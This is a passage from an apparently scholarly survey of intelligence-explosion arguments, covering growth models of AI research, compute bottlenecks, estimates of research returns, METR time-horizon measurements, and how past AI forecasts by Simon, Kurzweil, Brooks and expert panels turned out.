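Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating AI research would not quickly produce a machine that is good at everything. He reasons that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that most kinds of work give them nothing to practise on. The internet is full of working code, but for negotiation or management it mostly holds descriptions and advice. Training on these is like trying to learn chess from commentary without seeing any games. The title refers to Goodhart's law,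 the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. An isolated AI that used a set of tests to improve its successors would make them better at the tests, but not necessarily at the work the tests were meant to measure.

Reed considers two replies. To the first, that better algorithms will learn from far less data, he answers that this doesn't help when the relevant data don't exist. To the second, that AI researchers could simulate the missing experience, he answers that they couldn't check a simulation of something they don't yet understand, and that some facts, such as what customers will pay for, don't exist until real people make choices. He also doubts that isolated researchers could invent a general method of learning on the job, because they would have no varied set of problems to try it on. This last argument is weaker than the others, because researchers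 can test a learning method on any field with known answers by keeping that field out of the training data.

Even if Reed is right, an explosion in AI research is still possible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) separates the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ones, so AI research could accelerate while progress in medicine or management did not, especially since an AI can check whether an algorithm is faster but can't check a business strategy in the same way. Reed's argument is best seen as an objection to the leap from automated AI research to superintelligence. He doesn't rule out superintelligence, but thinks companies would have to reach it by using AI for real-world work.

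*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* argues that an AI system that can't make its successor share its goals has the same reason not to build it that people have not to build machines more capable than themselves. But people are building such machines anyway, so this reason may not stop AI systems either. The argument also assumes that AI systems will have goals of their own and be free to refuse the work.

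### A model of the feedback loop

The most important of Thorstad's doubts is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount after inflation led to fewer than one. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and chipmakers kept Moore's law going by spending far more on research. Thorstad points out that the decline comes from the nature of the problems, so it would continue even if machines did the research. But an intelligence explosion would also increase the supply of researchers. The outcome depends on whether that supply grows fast enough to make up for the rising difficulty, and economists have a standard model for comparing the two.

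Let *A* be the level of AI technology, measured by how much research work AI can do with a given amount of computing power. Let *R* be the research effort at any moment. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=A^{1-b}R$$

The number *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. A given effort always raises *A* by the same percentage if *b* is zero, but by a smaller percentage as *A* rises if *b* is positive. Dividing both sides by *A*<sup>1−b</sup> and adding up over time shows that *A*<sup>b</sup> grows in proportion to cumulative research effort, once the starting level is small by comparison. Each doubling of cumulative effort therefore produces 1/*b* doublings of *A*, and 1/*b* is the returns to research, *r*.

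With a fixed number of human researchers, progress slows whenever *b* is positive. Now suppose that AI does all the research, so that *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The equation becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=A^{2-b}$$

The time *A* takes to double is now proportional to *A*<sup>b−1</sup>. After each doubling, *A* is twice as large, so the next doubling takes 2<sup>b−1</sup> times as long. Since *b* = 1/*r*, that factor is

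$$2^{\frac{1}{r}-1}$$

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones take the following times:

| *r* | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Total for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | about 41 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | no finite total |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | no finite total |

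When *r* is 2, the waiting times shrink fast enough to add up to 12/(1 − 0.707), or about 41 months, and the model has a singularity at that point. When *r* is 1, growth is exponential. When *r* is 0.5, *A* rises by the same amount every year, so it eventually passes any level without accelerating. Solomonoff's example, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, is the extreme case where *b* is zero, meaning that ideas never get harder to find.

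Diminishing returns are therefore compatible with an explosion, as Thorstad's own example of computer chips shows. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort grew eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. That is about five doublings in transistors for each doubling in research effort, which gives an *r* of about 5, well above the threshold of 1. Chip progress didn't explode because people, not chips, did most of the research, and the number of people did not grow in proportion to the number of transistors.

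The model leaves out the fact that researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, so doubling their number usually less than doubles progress. Economists account for this with another exponent, which lowers *r*. The model also assumes that enough researchers can make up for lower ability. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that on this assumption some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

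The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that because *A* measures efficiency, runaway growth in *A* is an explosion in the amount of AI labour. He says no one has yet properly modelled an explosion in intelligence itself, which he suspects could go faster, since AI researchers could work on intelligence and efficiency together.

On the other hand, Ord thinks the usual equations make a singularity look too easy. In those equations, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time, but only because they use powers of *A*. If *A* grows at the rate *A* log *A* instead, it outruns every exponential but never reaches a singularity. Ord also shows that a singularity requires the generation time, or the time it takes to go around the feedback loop once, to approach zero. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can currently take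 three months or more. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, each generation could still bring very large gains, but the curve would never become vertical. Like Hutter, Ord thinks something would probably stop the growth before it became infinite anyway.

### The compute bottleneck

So far the model has included only researchers as an input to research. AI researchers also need computing power to run experiments, and a software explosion would have to happen before companies could build many more data centres. The available computing power would therefore limit the speed of research, however many AI researchers there were. This limit is called the compute bottleneck.

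Suppose research output *F* depends on labour *L* and computing power *K*, with equal weights:

$$F=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Economists call this a production function with constant elasticity of substitution. The elasticity *σ* measures how easily one input can replace the other. At *σ* = 0.5 the formula simplifies to 2*KL*/(*K* + *L*). When *K* and *L* are both 1, output is 1. Ten times as much labour raises it to 1.82, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. With *K* fixed, unlimited AI labour would at most double research output.

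The ceiling depends very strongly on the elasticity. With equal weights, unlimited labour can multiply output by up to

$$2^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

The ceiling on research speed is 2 times the current rate at an elasticity of 0.5, 16 times at 0.8, and 512 times at 0.9. At 1 or above there is no ceiling. A compute bottleneck could therefore rule out a singularity and still let research go many times faster than it does now.

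Whitfill and Wu work out what this means for an explosion with fixed computing power. If the elasticity is above 1, AI labour can replace computing power, and the outcome depends on the returns to research, as in the simple model. If it is below 1, AI labour alone can't sustain an explosion unless ideas get easier to find as technology advances, and in that case human researchers could set one off without AI. They find this fairly implausible.

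They then tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The companies bought so much more of it that its share of their costs rose, as one would expect if it can easily replace labour. On this reading, the elasticity is 2.58.

But AI models also grew. If researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, the relevant price is that of such an experiment, which rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate of the elasticity fell to −0.10. This elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

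Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no direct record of how much computing power each company used for research. They assumed it was a third of the amount used for training, in every company and every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, later estimated that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing power that year went to final training runs. The definitions may not match, but the gap shows how uncertain the data are. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the lower estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio of research to training computing power changed over time.

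Better data might settle whether experiments have to get larger as models do. Chan and colleagues report that researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, but that other results may not carry over to larger models. If AI gets better at making such predictions, the need for large experiments may limit its improvement less.

People may also slow research that is only partly automated. In Thorstad's example, engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm but not the rest, so the whole can never run more than ten times as fast. The same limit applies to a research project in which people still do a tenth of the work, but that limit rises if the human share keeps shrinking. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that explosive growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast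 enough.

### Estimates and why they disagree

Researchers estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. Tadepalli lists several published results:

| Authors | Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
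| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden wrote their paper for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. An earlier Forethought report, by Daniel Eth and Davidson, put *r* between 1 and 4. Most of the central estimates are above 1, but the ranges extend so far on both sides of 1 that only the estimate for language models clearly indicates acceleration.

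Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. In the simple model above, where the first doubling takes 12 months, the same speed-up would take a little over three years if *r* were 1.9 and about eight years if it were 1.2. How soon the speed-up happens therefore depends heavily on how fast progress already is when machines take over the research.

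All these estimates come from a period when companies were rapidly adding computing power, which makes them hard to apply to an explosion on fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many improvements to algorithms have helped mainly in larger training runs. If computing power stopped growing, such improvements might stop helping, and the true *r* would be lower than the historical estimates. Researchers also disagree about how much more efficient AI algorithms become each year, with estimates ranging from 1.5 times for small models to 10 times for the whole process of building a leading one.

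Tadepalli tries to avoid the assumption that many weak researchers equal one strong one. In his model, an explosion requires both that AI takes over a growing share of research tasks and that it does those tasks with ever less computing power. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks left to humans limit progress. If it only learns new tasks, the same computing power has to cover more of them. The returns to both must exceed 1, and his central estimates are 3.45 for new tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. When he varied the inputs at random across their plausible ranges, both exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion.

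The efficiency figure is the more believable of the two, but it is too close to 1 to settle the question. For new tasks, Tadepalli uses the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. He assumes that AI can do every research task below a certain length and none above it, and that AI research has the same mix of task lengths as a set of 96 test tasks. Each doubling of the time horizon would then automate about 60% of the work that people still do. But AI systems fail at some tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours and succeed at some longer ones, so length is only a rough guide to difficulty. His model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need. If that is a serious bottleneck, the 49% is too high.

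Davidson, Halperin and colleagues add a second feedback loop, in which better AI raises economic output and the extra income pays for more research. In a simulation they fitted to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. The simulation starts with software research already fully automated, so it doesn't predict when, or whether, that will happen.

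Cunningham and colleagues study the feedback from AI to AI research as it is now. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people use it in different ways. In a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of them explain that some writers use it for any such feedback, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. The paper instead defines self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no increase in staff, computing power or other outside inputs.

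Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. By their estimate, the loop of AI improving AI sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. If that whole gain came with those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but is getting stronger.

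The conclusion is sensible, but it depends on rough numbers. The engineers' estimate is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker. But the 15% threshold assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If the right figure is ten times, and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7% and the loop has already passed it. An average since early 2025 may also understate the latest value. The METR note calls the calibration "very loose" and says a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

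Good therefore overstates his case when he writes "unquestionably", as does Thorstad when he says the falsity of the singularity hypothesis should be uncontroversial. Theory can give the conditions for an explosion, but only measurement can show whether they hold, and measuring the speed of progress isn't enough. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that AI can improve rapidly without amplifying its own progress, for instance because companies keep adding chips, and that it can begin to amplify its own progress before anyone sees an acceleration. In Tadepalli's model, knowing how fast AI becomes more efficient would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together. Cunningham and colleagues consider it a major gap that AI companies have mostly not disclosed how they divide their research spending between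 staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers.

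## Forecasts and how they turned out

Theory doesn't fix a date for an intelligence explosion, but people have been predicting dates for advanced AI since the 1950s, and some of those dates have passed. Grading a forecast requires a date, a definition of the event that the forecaster sets in advance, and a judge, preferably one with no stake in the result.

A forecast's deadline, definitions and grading can all be flexible. "Within a few years" sets no clear date by which a forecast has failed. Definitions change, as Brooks (2026) shows with the flying car in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. The term used to mean a vehicle that could both drive on a road and fly, and companies now use it for electric helicopters without wheels. Other definitions are vague from the start. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber predicted an AI "Omega point" in 2040, and Armstrong and Sotala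 (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, warn that working out what would count as one takes a careful reading of his paper. Forecasters who grade themselves can also settle every doubtful case in their own favour.

### Simon, Kurzweil and the twenty-year habit

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in a 1957 lecture that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years late. The theorem forecast is harder to grade because it depends on which theorems count as important. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which was plainly false in 1985.

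Simon correctly forecast that a computer would beat the world chess champion, but it happened later than he predicted. Anyone who concluded in 1968 that it would never happen would have been more wrong than Simon.

Kurzweil made many predictions for 2009 and 2019 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). In 2010 he graded 147 of the 2009 predictions and judged 127 (86%) entirely or essentially correct. Volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, found the 2009 predictions about evenly split between right and wrong. A later group judged more than half of the 2019 predictions false. Part of the gap between Kurzweil's grade and the volunteers' may come from how each side divided his prose into separate predictions, but he also had an obvious interest in reading his own predictions generously. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, by Armstrong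 and two colleagues, uses Kurzweil's book as one of five case studies and concludes that experts are generally overconfident.

Kurzweil's main forecasts, for 2029 and 2045, are still open. Vinge's forecast has passed the thirty-year deadline in his paper's abstract, which ran out in 2023, but is still within the range given in the body, which ends in 2030.

Individual cases like these are easy to cherry-pick. Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to avoid this by using a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave even odds, or the median if a source reported several experts. If a forecaster dated only partial or superintelligent AI, he used that date unchanged.

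Armstrong and Sotala found that predicted dates for AI varied widely, often by fifty years, but about a third were 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. This was true of 21 of 62 predictions by experts and 13 of 33 by non-experts, and they concluded that the two groups were indistinguishable. They also tested the popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. They found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.

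The finding about experts turned out to be a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data didn't record who was an expert. They did record how each forecaster had arrived at a date, and one of the categories, "expert authority", had exactly 62 entries. Brooks, Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared on both sides of the comparison, depending on whether they had given reasons on that occasion. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by who had made them:

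| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

These percentages are based on small numbers, but the groups clearly differ. People who had chosen to work on human-level AI expected it much sooner than AI researchers in general. Three of the four groups still favored dates one or two decades away.

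Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest, and suggested that recent forecasts might contain the same errors. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the failures could not include long-range forecasts from recent decades, whose dates had not arrived by 2012.

Published forecasts probably lean toward early dates. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* gives two reasons: optimists are more likely to become AI experts, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. It concludes that AI predictions are less reliable than many other kinds but may still be fairly informative, which is a milder verdict than Armstrong and Sotala's.

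*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, contains unusually many checkable details. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027. They graded its first year themselves and found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Their later estimates were higher. At a steady 65%, an event that the scenario places 30 months after its start would arrive after about 46 months. That delay would make the scenario's dates wrong, but it would give little support to the view that the events are impossible.

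### Dated claims about humanoid robots

In July 2024, Elon Musk wrote on X that Tesla would have "genuinely useful" humanoid robots in low production for its own use in 2025 and, "hopefully," in high production for other companies in 2026. The 2025 forecast failed. In January 2026, Musk told investors that the robot was still in research and development and wasn't doing material work in Tesla's factories. The deadline for the 2026 target, which was more a hope than a forecast, hasn't passed yet.

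Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2025 that humanoid robots would be widely used in factories in less than five years. That means by early 2030, but he didn't say how many robots would count as wide use. His company sells products whose prospects depend on such forecasts.

Bank of America's forecast is easier to check. Fortune (2026) reports that the bank expects companies to ship 90,000 humanoid robots in 2026 and 1.2 million a year by 2030. At a steady growth rate, shipments would nearly double every year and total about 2.4 million robots worldwide from 2026 through 2030.

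The boldest forecasts are far higher. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, cites the head of a humanoid robot company who says the machines will be in 10% of American households by 2030. That means roughly 13 million homes, more than five times the bank's implied total for the whole world, factories included. Brooks says no technology has ever spread that fast, not even mobile phones or the internet. The charge of sensationalism is apt here, and Brooks also quotes a December 2025 Wall Street Journal story in which several of the industry's own leaders called humanoid robots overhyped.

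### Brooks's scorecard

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and spaceflight, with dates attached, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. Few others on either side of the debate have opened their forecasts to this much checking.

Most of his predictions take the form "no earlier than" a given year, so they fail only if the event comes early. If the first robot that can care for elderly people arrives in 2060, "no earlier than 2028" will still be correct. His many successes therefore show that he was right to reject other people's earlier dates, but not that he knows when the events will happen.

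Brooks's predictions about robots have held up well. He predicted that before 2028 no one would deploy a robot that could physically help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, or one that could carry a parcel from a van into a house. In mid-2026, 18 months before the deadline, he marked both predictions correct. He knew of no robot that could reliably do even one of the care tasks, and of no plausible demonstration of the delivery. He had also predicted that a robot able to get around almost any American home, including its steps and clutter, would not appear even in a laboratory before 2026. He still hadn't seen one, and now thinks his dates of 2030 for an expensive product and 2035 for an affordable one may be too early.

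Brooks's grading of his forecast for driverless taxis is more questionable. He had predicted that a service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points, even in a limited part of one major city, would not come before 2032. Waymo, Google's sister company, appears to have launched one years earlier. Brooks still counts his forecast as accurate because remote staff help the cars, whereas in 2018 everyone was promising cars that would drive themselves. People may well have meant cars without remote help, but his prediction didn't mention it.

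Brooks is more lenient about a second prediction, that fewer than fifty of the hundred biggest American cities would have driverless taxis before 2028. Here he counts services with remote staff. He is almost certain to be right whether or not they count, since Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. He does not count such services for the first prediction, which would be wrong if he did.

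Brooks also predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models as that thing, though he acknowledges that he did not foresee what it would be. But language models are deep neural networks, as he explains in the same scorecard, so an independent judge might well mark the prediction wrong.

Brooks hasn't always graded his own predictions favourably. He expected a conversational agent with long-term context to be in use by 2025. In January 2024 he judged this half right, because chatbots could by then hold a conversation without falling into recognizable patterns. Two years later he decided he had been too optimistic, since chatbots still had no proper memory of past events. He was also too optimistic in predicting weekly tourist flights to the edge of space by 2026.

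Brooks's scorecard omits his worst miss, a 2017 claim that programs understood code less well than a beginning student. The claim was about the present, so it had no date and can't fail as a forecast, but Brooks used it as evidence that machines were a long way from improving their own code. Less than nine years later he wrote that coding assistants had made "real progress", though he called this a narrow field. That field matters most for the prediction he was arguing against. The scorecard covers what he chose to predict in 2018, which was mostly about machines in the physical world, where his judgement has been best.

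Brooks's new predictions, for the decade to 2036, will be harder to grade. One is that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands". He adds that it could improve markedly and still be pathetic, so the grade will depend almost entirely on what the judge considers pathetic.

### Panels that expected too little

Organized forecasting tournaments remove some of these problems, because someone other than the forecaster writes the question and decides the answer. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a tournament in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate forecasting, made forecasts between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had an answer. The two groups were about equally accurate overall and clearly more accurate than educated members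 of the public, but both underestimated AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most. Language models did much better than expected on three benchmarks, including one of competition mathematics. An even bigger surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

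A common way to grade a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$B=(p-o)^2$$

A perfect forecast scores 0 and a confident, completely wrong one scores 1. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% scores 0.84. An uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.25. A single bad score proves little, because events with a probability of 2.3% should happen about once in 43 times. But the forecasters underestimated progress on several AI questions, which is stronger evidence against them. General pessimism about technology doesn't explain these errors, since both groups overestimated progress in climate technology.

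The same thing has since happened with a newer panel. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the problems in a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than predicted. However, the benchmark contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

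In the spring of 2026, when METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours, the panel's median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model with a time horizon of 3.1 hours.

Some forecasters have made the opposite mistake of expecting too much. In December 2024, the blog Planned Obsolescence registered predictions for the end of 2025 that proved somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. This is one person's record on a handful of questions, but it is a reason not to correct every forecast upwards automatically. A high score on a mathematics test also doesn't contradict Brooks's claims about robots. The panels' errors count against sceptics who doubted that AI would soon do well at mathematics and programming, not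 those who doubted that it would soon clean houses.

### Goldberg's warning of an AI winter

Goldberg warned that alarmist writing might hasten an AI winter, but he gave no date, so the warning can't strictly be proven wrong. Earlier slumps are some help in judging it.

Britain cut funding for AI research in 1974, after the Lighthill report found that the field had not delivered what its promoters had promised. The next slump began in the late 1980s. Companies had bought expert systems (programs that apply rules written by human specialists) and specialized computers to run them. The programs were expensive to maintain and failed in situations their rules didn't cover, and cheaper general-purpose machines destroyed the market for the specialized computers. In both cases, customers and funders lost interest because the technology disappointed them, and fear of machines that worked too well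 played no obvious part.

Since 2015, warnings about superintelligence have become far more common, but investment has still grown sharply. In Goldberg's own field, robotics, funding for humanoid robots rose from $0.7 billion in 2018 to $4.3 billion in 2025, according to a Bank of America estimate reported by Fortune. Data centres are growing too. Those with a capacity of at least 100 megawatts totalled 36 gigawatts worldwide in 2024, and the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030.

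More than a decade of alarm and rising investment is fairly good evidence against the mechanism Goldberg proposed, but it doesn't rule out a slump. Brooks, who has worked in AI for fifty years, calls the present wave of hype the craziest he has seen and doubts that the next decade's results will repay the investment. He expects most early humanoid robot companies to close quietly. If he is right, the cause will be the one Winfield described, which is that the machines couldn't do what was promised.

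### What experts expect now

The panel's most recent figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from a survey conducted between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The experts include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. The institute asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

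The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, so it is not the year by which experts think AGI is more likely than not. Multiplying the medians gives only about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75), which puts the even-odds year between the two. This estimate is rough because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person. Unusually, the panel will also decide by majority whether its own forecast has come true.

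*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's early forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies say about imminent superintelligence. The experts still take the possibility of very large effects seriously. On average, they gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be comparable to that of electricity, a 24% chance that it will be comparable to that of agriculture, and an 11% chance that it will be comparable to that of the rise of humans. Those estimates have gone up since the summer of 2025.

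The panel answered questions about capabilities, which bear only indirectly on an intelligence explosion. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers directly about such an explosion for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

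Only two of the 25 researchers interviewed clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But in 16 interviews, researchers raised technical doubts about explosive growth, mentioning limits on computing power in 11 of them and limits on data in five. Fifteen researchers distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the hardest part would be telling good ideas from bad ones, because AI can already produce plenty of both.

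Two researchers could both accept the definition that Field and colleagues gave them and still have quite different futures in mind. The definition describes AI that develops better AI "faster and better than the last time", which would be faster than any exponential growth, but it calls the result exponential growth.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One company researcher explained the difference by saying that people inside the labs had watched sceptical arguments fail every couple of years. An academic said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Several researchers pointed out that believers tend to join the companies, and some said that companies that depend on investors have reason to exaggerate. These explanations could all be true,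 so a researcher's employer is a poor guide to who is right.

The study shows what reasons researchers give, but not how common their views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the 25 who accepted were probably more interested in the subject than those who didn't. Ten of the 25 were found through personal contacts or other participants, and the team used an AI model, Claude, to sort some of the answers into categories. A smaller set of interviews, Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), had a similar result on one issue. Forethought asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that each employee had been replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The researchers thought a shortage of computing power for experiments would probably hold research back even with 900 times as much mental labour.

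### Why the dates differ by decades

Much of the disagreement is about what the date refers to. Kurzweil forecasts that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, meaning that it can't be told apart from a person in conversation. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI has to beat most professionals in every office job, so one occupation that is hard to automate could delay it for years. Neither definition requires physical work, but Simon's forecast, made in 1965, covered all work, including manual trades such as plumbing.

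Brooks's dates are late partly because he is usually predicting a later stage of a technology's adoption. In a 2026 essay on the speeds of different kinds of change, he argues that technologies that reshaped the world economy, from sailing ships to electrification, each took more than fifty years of continuous large-scale use to do so. A forecast that an AI system will match human researchers in 2030 may therefore be compatible with a forecast that the economy will look much the same in 2050.

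Other disagreements are real. A forecaster who thinks AI will soon speed up AI research expects the later milestones to follow the first ones quickly. One who thinks limited computing power or missing data will slow that loop may expect the same early milestones but puts the later ones decades further away. The panel's survey in April and May 2026 asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037, though METR's latest figure was less than one and a half doublings from eight hours.

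Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounts for only about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. The other half comes from each expert's own uncertainty, so a reader who knew which expert to trust would still face a wide range of dates.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters, found that every group had brought its dates forward in recent years and that none looked especially reliable. Repeated revisions in the same direction suggest that forecasters have reacted too slowly to the evidence, because anyone who expects to shorten a forecast next year has a reason to shorten it now. But this argument holds only as long as the revisions keep going in that direction. Forecasters can also move their dates too far forward, and they have very little chance to discover the mistake when those dates are ten or twenty years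 away.

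## Measurements of AI progress and of AI doing AI research

Researchers can already measure how quickly AI is improving, though they will have to wait decades to check forecasts for 2050. It is harder to determine whether AI itself is speeding up that improvement. Progress could also speed up because companies keep adding staff and chips, so only a speed-up caused by AI would be direct evidence of an intelligence explosion.

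### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. For its original study, METR gave skilled people a set of tasks, mostly in software, and paid them extra for speed or success. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, so a task that took one person two hours and another eight counts as a four-hour task. METR then gives AI systems the same tasks and fits a curve to each system's successes and failures. One way to write such a curve is

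$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *P* is the probability that the system completes a task of length *t*, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

A long time horizon doesn't make a system reliable. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more for 50% success, but only 3.1 hours for 80%. If the first figure were exactly 16 hours, a curve through both points would give a 91% chance of success on a one-hour task, and a 99% chance only on tasks of about four minutes. The four-minute figure is very rough because it is far from both points.

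METR has published these 50% horizons:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

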